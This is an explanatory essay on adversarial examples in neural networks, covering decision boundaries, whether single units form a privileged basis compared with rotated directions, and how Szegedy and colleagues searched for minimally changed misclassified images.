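# Adversarial examples as evidence about hidden decision boundaries

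## Decision boundaries, activation space and what was assumed about both before 2013

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so slightly that people would keep its label, although a machine-learning system now gives it a different one. In the standard case, two versions of a photograph look identical on a screen, but a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, or weights, which a training procedure sets from examples) puts them in different categories. A surface dividing the categories must therefore pass between the two versions, where no person would have drawn it. This makes adversarial examples evidence about surfaces that nobody can observe directly.

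*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and made two claims about trained image networks. The first is that a random mixture of a network's late units is as open to interpretation as any single unit, which suggests that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. The second is that a well-chosen change, too small to see, can make a network misclassify almost any image. Each claim contradicted something researchers had taken for granted. Three of the paper's seven authors, Dumitru Erhan, Ian Goodfellow and Rob Fergus, had published work of the kind that the first claim put in doubt.

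### Input space and its regions

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose a sorting machine measures the weight and redness of each piece of fruit and labels it lemon, apple or tomato. Every possible fruit is then a point on a graph of redness against weight. The classifier assigns a label to every point on the graph, including points where no fruit will ever fall. A decision region is the set of all points with the same label, and a decision boundary is a line where two regions meet. Bishop and Bishop (2024), in *Deep Learning*, give the same definition for inputs with any number of measurements. The two highest-scoring labels tie on the boundary, so crossing it changes the output.

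The simplest rule stores one typical example for each label and gives each input the label of the nearest example. Its boundary between two labels is the straight line halfway between the two stored examples. Other rules give more irregular boundaries, and the region for one label can consist of several pieces that do not touch, as the teaching page *Decision Boundaries* notes.

An image is also a point, but with more coordinates. The textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* uses the example of a handwritten digit on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which is a list of 784 numbers. Input space, the set of all possible inputs, then has 784 dimensions. A digit classifier divides this space among ten labels, and the boundary between them is a surface of 783 dimensions. Nearly all of the space consists of images that look like television static, and the classifier assigns each of those one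 of the ten labels too.

Such a surface cannot be viewed directly, and training does not produce a usable formula for it, but its general structure is known, at least for networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting geometry. The inputs for which a first-layer unit's sum is exactly zero form a flat cut through input space, with the unit on to one side and off to the other. Two such units can divide a plane into four pieces. Units in later layers add further cuts, which bend where they meet the earlier ones. Inside any one of the resulting blocks (polytopes) no unit switches on or off, so the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplication and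 one addition. The points inside a block where two labels tie therefore also form a flat surface, and the full decision boundary is made of flat facets that meet at angles. Anyone with the weights can compute a given facet, but surveying them all is much harder because the number of blocks grows exponentially with the number of units.

Test accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, is the share of correct labels on images not used in training, and it is a poor guide to where the decision boundaries lie. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images, but even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. An accuracy of 98 per cent means that roughly 98 in every 100 images from the same source fall inside the right region, but an image very close to the boundary counts the same as one in the middle of a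 broad region. Two networks could agree on all 10,000 test images and still divide the space between those images quite differently. A wrongly labelled pocket also has almost no effect on accuracy if the source almost never produces an image inside it, however close the pocket lies to ordinary images.

### How large is a small change?

To say how close, one needs a measure of distance, and the literature uses several. Let x be an image with n pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and let r be the list of changes, so that the altered image is x + r. The size of r is its distortion, and three versions of it recur:

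- Euclidean length, ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + rₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points in input space;
- root-mean-square change per pixel, √((r₁² + … + rₙ²)/n), which is the Euclidean length divided by √n;
- largest change to any pixel, max |rᵢ|.

For a digit image √n is 28, so a root-mean-square change of 0.05 is a Euclidean length of 1.4. The measures can rank two changes differently. Shifting every pixel of a digit by 0.05 gives a Euclidean length of 1.4 and a largest change of 0.05, while turning a single black pixel white reduces the Euclidean length to 1 but raises the largest change to 1. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, a root-mean-square change of 0.05 is a Euclidean length of about 19. A distortion figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure and the image size. Szegedy and colleagues minimised Euclidean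 length when they searched for altered images, but reported root-mean-square change per pixel.

### Activation space and its axes

A network computes a label from an image's pixels through a series of layers. Each layer is a set of units, also called neurons, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the outputs of the layer below. A layer with 100 units thus turns an image x into a list of 100 numbers, written φ(x). This list is a point in the layer's activation space, where each coordinate is the output of one unit.

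Each unit is one axis of that space, and the axes together make up the native basis. If eᵢ is the list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else, the inner product ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ is the activation of unit i. A direction v is any weighted combination of units, and ⟨φ(x), v⟩ measures how far the image's point lies along it. A unit is a direction with all the weight in one place.

In a layer with only two units, an image might produce activations 3 and 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves this point in place but changes its coordinates to (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and (1 − 3)/√2 ≈ −1.41. The rotation loses no information, because rotating the axes back recovers 3 and 1 exactly. Distances between images also stay the same. If the next layer's weights are rotated with the axes, every weighted sum that layer computes is unchanged.

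Rotating the axes of a layer's activation space may make them harder to interpret, even though the layer still contains the same information. Suppose one unit responds to loops and the other to straight strokes. After the rotation, the first axis measures the sum of the two responses, and the second measures the stroke response minus the loop response. A person who inspected the new axes one at a time would find that each mixes the two features. The units could also be the ones that mix features, while the rotated axes separate them.

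In a purely linear network, there is no reason to expect the clean axes to be the units, since, as Black and colleagues point out, one can write its weights and activations in any basis. A ReLU changes this because it acts on each unit separately and sets negative values to zero. If it acted on the rotated coordinates above, it would wipe out the −1.41. The native basis is then privileged, meaning that the network's design or training makes it different from a random rotation of itself. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that features of the input can line up with single units in a privileged basis, but need not. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied the running list of numbers that a transformer, the design behind current language models, passes from layer to layer. Its single coordinates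 have special significance in practice, although in theory they should not, and the three researchers provisionally attribute this to a training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

### Reading a network one unit at a time

Before 2013, researchers usually worked out what a unit represented by looking at the inputs that activated it most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned this into an optimisation problem, which they called activation maximisation. They held the weights fixed, started from a random image, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the chosen unit's activation, while keeping the image's Euclidean length constant. They reasoned that the pattern producing the strongest response could serve as a first-order description of the unit. To their surprise, nine random starts mostly led to the same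 pattern, both for digits and for photographic patches of 12 by 12 pixels. On patches of 20 by 20, the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and they doubted that simple descriptions of single units would work for larger images.

In the same year, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues published *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, which scored each hidden unit for invariance. They treated each unit as a feature detector and set its threshold so that it fired on about 1 per cent of random inputs. Then they found the inputs that activated it most strongly and checked how often it still fired when those inputs shifted or rotated a little, for instance over neighbouring frames of a video. The score was this local firing rate divided by the overall rate, so it was high for units that were both selective and steady.

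The best-known result of the period is the "cat neuron". In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, without any labels. They were motivated partly by the conjecture in neuroscience that some cells respond to only one kind of object (the "grandmother neuron"). They then tested every unit as a detector. The best one for human faces was right on 81.7 per cent of test images, and the best one for cat faces on about 75 per cent, where a detector that always answered "no" would score 64.8 per cent. The images that activated these units most strongly showed faces and cats. The figures deserve some caution because they are for the best unit at the best of 20 thresholds, chosen on the same images used to calculate the score. Le and colleagues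 compared the units with untrained networks, simple pixel filters and other learning methods, but not with mixtures of units from their own trained layer. The result therefore shows that a unit can be a fair cat detector, but leaves open whether single units are better detectors than other directions in activation space.

Two papers from November 2013 extended the practice to networks trained on labelled photographs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied feature maps, each of which is one detector applied at every position in the image. For each map they took the nine strongest responses, set all other activations in the layer to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse to see which pixels had produced each response. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to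 dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. The pictures also exposed faults in the first two layers of an existing design, and accuracy rose once Zeiler and Fergus used smaller filters and placed them closer together.

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) used a simpler method in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. They ran a unit over about 10 million image regions and displayed the regions with the highest activations. Some units responded to people or text, and one responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They thought the layer combined a few units tuned to particular classes with a representation of shape, texture and colour spread over many units, rather than having one unit per concept.

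According to Szegedy and colleagues, all this work implicitly assumed that the units of a late layer form "a distinguished basis", one especially suited to reading off meaning. The assumption was reasonable, given what was known at the time. Computer vision had relied for a decade on hand-built features such as SIFT and HOG, which record how strongly the edges in each small block of an image run in each orientation. An engineer could say what each number in such a feature measured. The first layers of trained networks were just as easy to interpret, with filters for edges and for contrasts of colour. Neuroscientists had made progress for a century by recording from single cells, and had found motion detectors in the frog's retina and edge detectors in the visual cortex. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, suggested that representations differ in how far they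 entangle the factors behind the data, such as the object, its pose and the lighting in a photograph. Researchers hoped that training would separate these factors, and giving each factor its own unit would be a natural way to do so.

### The small ball around an image

The other assumption, local smoothness, concerns input space. The images x + r whose distortion r is smaller than some small radius ε fill a ball around the image x. If a network generalises well and labels x correctly, the assumption is that it also labels every image in the ball correctly, with high probability. Some such ball exists around any correctly labelled image that does not lie exactly on a boundary, so the assumption is trivial unless ε is large enough to matter, say as large as the smallest change that a person would notice.

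As a statement about the world this is hardly controversial. A change that nobody can see does not turn a cat into a truck. For an older family of classifiers, kernel methods, it is also close to a statement about the algorithm. A typical kernel classifier scores an input by its nearness to stored training examples xᵢ:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₂² / 2σ²)

The αᵢ are weights from training, and σ sets how far each example's influence reaches. The steepest slope of the bell-shaped term is about 0.61/σ. A change r can therefore move the score by at most 0.61 · Σ|αᵢ| · ‖r‖₂ / σ, and an image whose score clears the threshold by m keeps its label for every change shorter than mσ / (0.61 · Σ|αᵢ|). With a broad σ and moderate weights, this guarantee covers a usefully large ball around the image. The designer chooses σ and so controls smoothness directly.

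A deep network has no setting equivalent to σ. The arguments for depth concerned generalisation over long distances. Two views of one object from different angles can be far apart in pixel space, and many layers of nonlinear units were expected to let a network give both the same label even with no training example near one of them. Szegedy and colleagues observed that these arguments rest on the unstated assumption that generalisation over short distances already works.

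The tests available at the time seemed to support this. When Zeiler and Fergus shifted and rescaled five sample images, the first layer's activations changed sharply, the top layer's changed much less, and the output stayed stable. The network was less stable under rotation. But shifting and rescaling a digit traces only a few curves through input space, while the ball around that digit extends in 784 independent directions. The assumption covers every point in the ball, and tests along those curves leave nearly all of them unchecked.

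## Comparing single units with random directions

Szegedy and colleagues took the usual way of interpreting a unit, which is to look at the images that activate it most, and applied it to random directions in activation space. The top images for a random direction looked about as coherent as those for a single unit. A random direction mixes every unit in the layer, so its top images should have had little in common if meaning belonged to the individual units.

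### The experiment of 2013

The comparison needs a trained network, a layer with activations φ(x), and a set of images I that played no part in training. For unit i, one computes ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ for every image in I and keeps the images with the highest values. One then draws a random vector v, with one entry for each unit in the layer, and keeps the images with the highest values of ⟨φ(x), v⟩. The two searches differ only in the vector:

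x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩  and  x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, with x ranging over I

The first network was a convolutional network for MNIST digits, and the MNIST test images served as I. Szegedy and colleagues printed four rows of about ten images for single units and four for random directions, and named the stroke that each row seemed to share. They described one unit, whose row consisted of zeros, fives and sixes, as sensitive to a lower round stroke. Another unit's row held fives, sixes and nines, with a round stroke at the upper left. One random direction produced a row of twos with a loop at the lower left, and another produced twos and threes with a round stroke at the upper right.

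They then repeated the comparison on AlexNet, a larger convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and used ImageNet's validation images as I. Again, the rows looked meaningful for both units and random directions.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the native basis is no better than a random one for inspecting φ(x), and that meaning lies mostly in the space as a whole. This cast doubt on the hope that each factor behind an image would have its own unit. They pointed to a parallel in word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Directions between word vectors capture relations and analogies, but the vectors are stable only up to a rotation, so a single coordinate is unlikely to mean anything.

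### What the top images leave open

The paper's abstract refers to "various methods of unit analysis", but its experiments on units only look at the top images. Szegedy and colleagues did not count how many units or directions gave a coherent row, or ask judges to rate the rows without knowing which came from units. Anyone who looks for a shared stroke in ten handwritten digits has a good chance of finding one, and the descriptions are also rather flexible. The researchers labelled one unit as sensitive to an upper round stroke "or lower straight stroke", and gave one random direction a similar either-or label.

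A more basic problem is that the top-ranked images may look coherent for almost any direction, whatever the units mean. Suppose a layer has only two units, and training has gathered the images of each digit into a tight cluster. The twos lie within 0.5 of the point (4, 1), the fives within 0.5 of (1, 4), and the sevens within 0.5 of (1, 1). Both units are clearly meaningful, since the first detects twos and the second detects fives.

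A direction 20 degrees from the first unit's axis has weights 0.94 and 0.34. The centre of the twos scores 0.94 × 4 + 0.34 × 1 = 4.1, the centre of the fives 2.3 and the centre of the sevens 1.3. No image scores more than 0.5 above or below the centre of its cluster, so every two outranks every five, and the top ten images are all twos. Images of different digits can mix in the top ten only if the centres of their clusters score within 1 of each other. A single digit fills the top ten for about 71 per cent of all directions, and at most two digits can share it for the rest.

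Someone who saw only the top rows would therefore conclude that random directions are as meaningful as units, even though this layer has a perfect unit for twos and another for fives. The difference appears further down the ranking, where the first unit has the same low activation of about 1 for fives and sevens, while the tilted direction has a clearly higher activation for fives than for sevens.

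The late layers of a classifier probably have some of this structure, because the output layer has to separate the classes using only weighted sums of the last hidden activations. Most of the digit rows printed in 2013 contain only one to three different digits, as the example would predict. Clustering by class may not fully explain the rows, since some share a stroke across several digits. But the experiment cannot distinguish between meaning that is spread evenly over all directions and meaning that is concentrated in the units but not visible in the top images. It also lacked a baseline, such as random directions in an untrained network or in the raw pixels, to show how much of the coherence was due to training.

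### Rotating a whole layer and counting its detectors

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted the concepts that the axes matched instead of relying on a viewer's impression. They took the 2013 claim as their default hypothesis. If most directions in activation space correspond to some interpretable concept, then rotating the axes will change which concepts they match, but not how many. If training instead settles on a special set of axes, rotating them should reduce the number.

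1. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers.
2. They passed these images through a version of AlexNet that had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene from 2.4 million photographs (the Places205 collection), and recorded the activation maps of the 256 units in conv5, its last convolutional layer.
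3. For each unit they found the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceeded, over all images and positions. They enlarged each map to the size of the image and marked the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each pair of a unit and a concept, they divided the number of pixels that both covered by the number that at least one of them covered. If this overlap was above 0.04, the unit counted as a detector for the concept. A unit that passed for several concepts kept only the best one.
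5. They counted how many different concepts had at least one detector.
6. They drew a random rotation Q from SO(256), the set of all rotations of a 256-dimensional space, applied it to the activations, and repeated the thresholding, matching and counting with the rotated axes in place of the units.

After the rotation, the layer had 80 per cent fewer distinct concept detectors. Bau and colleagues also applied partial rotations Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full random rotation), and the number of detectors fell as α increased.

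The rotation Q loses no information, and if the layers above begin by undoing it, the network gives the same output as before for every input. The original and rotated networks therefore have the same accuracy and the same decision boundaries, so accuracy and decision boundaries cannot show whether a network's units are interpretable.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation in a later and longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, ten times on each of two further AlexNets, one for scenes and one for ImageNet objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

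Their comparison of individual detectors helps explain why the two experiments disagreed. For five concepts, they compared the best single unit with the best axis of a rotated layer. For most concepts, the unit was better both visually and by overlap score. For some, including heads, the rotated axis's top images looked highly consistent, but its overlap with the concept was lower over the whole dataset. As in the two-unit example, the rest of the data can show a difference that isn't visible in the top images. Szegedy and colleagues could therefore have described their rows of images accurately and still drawn too strong a conclusion from them.

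The rotation test has limits. Szegedy and colleagues framed their claim around the last feature layer, while conv5 lies below AlexNet's fully connected layers, so the two experiments may not concern the same kind of layer. The test also covers only the concepts in Broden, so a direction that responds reliably to something else does not count as a detector. The overlap threshold of 0.04 is also lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 1,500 and the two share only 100, the overlap is 100/2,400, or about 0.042, and the unit counts as a detector. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not the relative order of the networks they compared.

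Bau and colleagues asked online raters to check the labels for individual units. The raters saw 15 images for each unit, with its most active patches highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of them. At conv5, 194 of the 256 units counted as interpretable. For these units, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by other people. At the first layer they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few suitable words for simple patterns. The raters did not judge the rotated axes, so the 80 per cent drop applies to matches with labelled concepts, and human judgements might not show a drop of the same size.

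Random rotation is also a weak baseline. A random direction in 256 dimensions gives each unit a weight of about 1/16 in magnitude, so every rotated axis mixes the whole layer, with only a small contribution from each unit. Single units can be better than such mixtures without being the best axes available.

The alignment between units and concepts also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues compared otherwise similar scene networks trained with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. Batch normalisation sharply reduced the number of detectors, even though accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. They suspected that it lets training rotate a layer's axes more easily. But three more runs from different random starting weights ended with about as many detectors as the first.

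### Why activation functions single out some axes

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network could still learn its task from a rotated layer. They froze the scene network up to the pooling step that follows conv5, rotated the activations there, and trained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.7, compared with 51.9 when they retrained the same layers without rotation. The rotation therefore made almost no difference to how well the upper layers could learn the task.

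Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, ran a similar experiment with the opposite result. They used a small convolutional network that correctly classified 92 per cent of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They rotated the first layer's weighted sums, froze that layer and retrained all the layers above it. Then they did the same to the second layer and each later layer in turn. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights, and the increase was larger for deeper layers.

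The two experiments applied the rotation at different points. Zhou and colleagues rotated the outputs of the activation function. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of these outputs, so suitable weights can compensate for any rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated the weighted sums before the activation function, so the function received the wrong inputs.

A ReLU discards different information depending on the axes along which it acts. Suppose the weighted sums of two units are 1 and −1. The ReLU then outputs (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (1 − 1)/√2 = 0 and (−1 − 1)/√2 ≈ −1.41. The ReLU now outputs (0, 0), and no later layer can recover the −1.41. For the opposite point, with weighted sums of −1 and 1, the rotated coordinates are 0 and 1.41, and the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The activation function makes the native basis privileged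 because its effect depends on the axes and training finds weights that suit one set of them.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the causal role of the activation function by applying it along a different set of directions from the units' own axes. He did this in small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, for MNIST and CIFAR images. To find where the activations ended up, he swept a narrow cone through activation space and recorded the share of activation vectors inside it at each angle. If that share peaks each time the cone passes an axis, activations gather around that axis.

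After training, the activations clustered around the new directions and not around the units. There was no comparable pattern before training. Bird had removed the activation function from the layers that fed the compressed code, so the function could not have produced the pattern just by bounding its inputs. He trained with plain gradient descent with momentum because other training methods might themselves favour certain axes. In one representative network, with 24 units and 48 privileged directions, the activations clustered strongly around some of the directions and hardly at all around others. The networks were small and the task was simple, but Bird changed the suspected cause and observed the effect, whereas the rotation test only measures a finished network.

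A unit can be easier to interpret than a random direction and still have several unrelated meanings. Suppose one unit responds to dog faces and to arrays of dots, as a unit described by Girshick and colleagues did, while a second responds to wheels and to printed text. An axis halfway between them responds to all four, so each unit is still easier to interpret than the rotated axis. An activation function distinguishes the unit axes from other directions, but it doesn't limit how many features can share an axis. Superposition is the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Bird cautions that even activations well aligned with the axes would only suggest that units stand for separate concepts.

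### Whether separate networks arrive at the same axes

Comparing networks with one another avoids Network Dissection's dependence on a list of human concepts. If training favors particular axes, two networks trained separately should have similar units, even if nobody can name what those units respond to. If the axes are arbitrary, the two networks may still arrange images in the same way relative to one another, but a unit in one network should resemble individual units in the other no more than it resembles random mixtures of them.

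Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure for this comparison. They show both networks the same images, record each unit's responses, and pair the units so that the average correlation between paired response profiles is as high as possible. When the networks differ in size, a unit can split its weight among several partners, but all units in a network must have the same total weight. This prevents a large network from scoring well just because it contains a match for every unit in the other network. In their example, two unrelated networks have three units each, and a third network contains all six response profiles. Matching each unit of a small network to its best partner in the large one gives a perfect score, whereas soft matching gives 0.5.

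They then rotated one network's axes in small steps and recomputed the score. Two ResNet20 networks that had started from different random weights matched best in their native axes, and the match fell gradually as the rotation increased. The result held for both early and late layers, between ResNet20 and a different design, VGG16, and between networks trained on different sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Rotation doesn't change the distances between images, so a change in the score can only come from the axes.

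Brown and colleagues measured agreement between networks in a different way and found much less of it. They trained pairs of ResNet20s, with layers up to 32 times the usual width, and computed the best one-to-one matching between the units of each pair. The correlation between matched units barely changed with width and stayed well below 1, the value that identical axes would give. Except among the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than untrained pairs. The researchers took this as evidence against the idea that training leads to one set of axes.

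The results are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Khosla and Williams compared the native axes of a trained network with rotated axes of the same network, and found that the native axes matched better than chance. Brown and colleagues compared the match with perfect agreement and found that it fell far short. Their comparison with untrained networks is harder to interpret, because training changes both the axes and the arrangement of images in activation space, and either change could lower the correlation. A rotation changes only the axes, so it is the better test of whether they are arbitrary.

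Brown and colleagues also found that which axes a network ends up with depends heavily on its early layers. When they froze the first two blocks of layers from one trained network and trained a second network's remaining layers on top from new random weights, the units of the two networks matched much more closely. Several sets of axes therefore seem to work equally well.

Units without an evident meaning also matter to a network's performance, a finding Khosla and Williams cite from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), by Morcos and colleagues. A list of interpretable units therefore omits some of the units that affect performance.

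### Looking for better axes than the units

Random directions are the weakest baseline for comparison with single units. A more demanding test is to search for good directions and compare the units with those.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, made such a search with an automatic score for interpretability. A direction's score is the average similarity between the five images that activate it most, using a measure of perceptual similarity based on a trained image network. To check this measure, they used an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two further images would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues applied their measure to the same task and compared the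 results with the participants' choices. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers of the network and was weaker in later ones.

They therefore restricted the main comparison to an early layer with 256 units, in a network trained on CIFAR-10. To find candidate directions, they grouped the layer's activations into 256 clusters and took the direction of each cluster's centre. These directions scored higher for interpretability than the units and than directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of directions. Adding the activations of two units lowered the score for most pairs, but for a fair number the sum was more interpretable than either unit alone.

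Part of this advantage may come from the method. A direction that points at a cluster will have members of that cluster as its top images, and images with similar activations tend to look alike, so a score based on the top five will favour it. Klindt and colleagues partly addressed this objection by repeating the image-choice task with images from the middle of each direction's range. The task became harder for both units and clusters, but clusters still scored higher. The difference was largest when the researchers judged similarity by colour and smallest when they judged it by category label.

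The result has two further limitations. People judged only the units, so the claim that they would find the cluster directions clearer rests on a moderately accurate stand-in for human judgement. When Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on untrained networks, the clusters were again more interpretable than the units, so some of the gap must come from the images and the network's design rather than from anything the network learned.

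De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the native axes of language models with random rotations and with the best rotation they could find. In 12 models from six families, they studied the residual stream, the running list of numbers that Elhage and colleagues had examined. No activation function acts on the stream's coordinates one by one, so there is less reason to expect a privileged basis here than in a layer of ReLUs.

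In one comparison, researchers gave two models the same 627 sentences. Using some of the sentences, they matched each unit of one model to the axis of the other that correlated with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively. They then measured the correlation of the matched pairs on held-out sentences. With one model as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference is small, but all 12 pairs of models showed it. Two copies of the reference model that differed only in their random seed matched somewhat better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

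De Varda and colleagues then used an optimisation procedure to find the rotation that gave the best match, again with a final check on data not used in the search. The best rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target. The clearest figures come from a comparison with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Across all the language-responsive parts of the brain, the average correlation in the first experiment was 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the second experiment, the values were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. All of these correlations are weak, but in both experiments the native axes' improvement over random axes was only about a third of the best rotation's.

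The gap was wider when the targets were features a linguist could name, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. Native axes beat random ones by an average of 0.018 to 0.054, depending on the feature set. A rotation tailored to each feature may have an unfair advantage over the native axes, which must serve all the features at once, so De Varda and colleagues also searched for one rotation to serve all 16 feature tasks. It performed almost as well as the separate ones, with correlations from about 0.58 to 0.78. The same space therefore contains a much better set of axes for these features, but the researchers had to specify the features in advance to find it.

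De Varda and colleagues also traced how the advantage of native axes develops during training, using saved copies of models of five sizes. At the start the advantage was close to zero (0.003 on average, not statistically significant). By the end it had grown to 0.014, with most of the growth late in training. Training must therefore account for most of the advantage. The training algorithm may be the cause, as Elhage and colleagues had proposed, but de Varda and colleagues did not test this.

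Image networks may lie nearer to the other end of the scale. De Varda and colleagues report that a related 2026 study by Khosla and others found privileged axes in vision and hearing networks and in the brain's sensory areas, with the native axes much closer to the best rotation than in language models. They suggest that language may require a network to reuse units for more purposes. If the difference is real, a result about units in an image classifier may be a poor guide to units in a language model.

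### What remains of the claim about units

The strong version of the 2013 claim, that single units are no different from random combinations of units, has not held up. Rotating a layer removed most of its matches to labelled concepts in three AlexNets and reduced the match between separately trained networks for both images and language. Bird's experiment identified the activation function as a cause, at least in small networks, because moving it also moved the axes along which activations gathered.

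The evidence better supports the more general suggestion that the information lies in the space as a whole. Researchers who searched for directions instead of drawing them at random found some that were more interpretable than the units by their measures, and in language models the best ones were far from the native axes. Units are better to inspect than arbitrary directions, but inspecting only units misses features that the layer represents along other directions.

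Interpretability researchers therefore have reason to study both single units and other directions in activation space, and de Varda and colleagues draw the same conclusion about current methods. Many of these methods use only the distances and angles between activations. Rotation does not change these quantities, so the methods cannot detect whatever is special about the native axes. An analysis of single units alone can miss structure that lies along other directions.

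All of these tests use photographs, handwritten digits or ordinary sentences, which are the kinds of input the networks were designed for. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own experiment. They wrote that inspecting top images reveals something about how φ treats a particular subset of inputs, but "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain". A unit that responds to cats in every photograph of a test set could respond to almost anything in the input space between those photographs, and so could any better direction a search might find.

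## Searching for the nearest misclassified image

In their other experiment, Szegedy and colleagues started from an image that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network, and the changes were hard to see.

### How the search works

The search begins with an image x, which has n pixel values, and a wrong label l. Ideally it would solve this problem:

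minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here f(x + r) is the label the network gives to the altered image. The second condition keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is still an image.

Solving this exactly is hard. One difficulty is that the condition f(x + r) = l is either true or false. A slight adjustment to r usually leaves the label as it was, so the condition gives no hint about which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the network's loss for label l, a number that falls gradually as the network gives l a higher probability. They then minimised

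c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes weight updates during training, can also compute in one pass how this sum responds to each pixel. As in activation maximisation, the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The search used L-BFGS to minimise the sum, a standard method that follows the slope and uses its recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing.

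The constant c controls how strongly the search penalizes distortion. If c is very large, the search leaves the image almost untouched, and the label stays the same. If c is very small, the search reaches label l easily, but r may be longer than necessary. The researchers searched over values of c to find the best compromise. Their paper says they looked for the minimum c that works, but c multiplies the length of r in the printed formula, so the shortest successful change should come from the largest c at which the label still switches.

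### Why the result is only an upper bound

Suppose the search returns a change r of length 1.6. The network gives x and x + r different labels, so the straight line between them crosses a decision boundary. The nearest boundary is therefore at most 1.6 from x.

The nearest misclassified image may be closer to the original than the one the search finds. The loss of a deep network has many local minima, and L-BFGS can settle in one that is not the lowest. The search also targets a single label, while the nearest boundary may border a different one. For example, the altered AlexNet photographs in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" were all classified as "ostrich", whatever they originally showed.

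*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) computed the exact distance for small ReLU networks. Such a network divides input space into flat-sided blocks. The algorithm starts in the block that contains x and lists that block's walls by their distance from x, counting any piece of the decision boundary as a wall. It then repeatedly takes the nearest wall off the list. If that wall is a piece of the decision boundary, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it enters the block on the other side and adds that block's walls to the list. Every wall still on the list is at least as far away as the one just taken, so the first piece of decision boundary it reaches is the nearest. However, the number of blocks to visit can grow exponentially.

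On MNIST digits, the exact method found misclassified images with 31.6 per cent less Euclidean distortion, on average, than the Carlini-Wagner attack, a later search similar to the 2013 one. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a smaller average gap for that attack on a very small network. When distortion was measured by the largest change to any pixel, the attack came within 11.6 per cent of the true minimum on average, although in many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent lower than the attack's result. If the true minimum was also about 30 per cent lower than the 2013 search's result, a reported length of 1.6 could mean a true distance of about 1.1.

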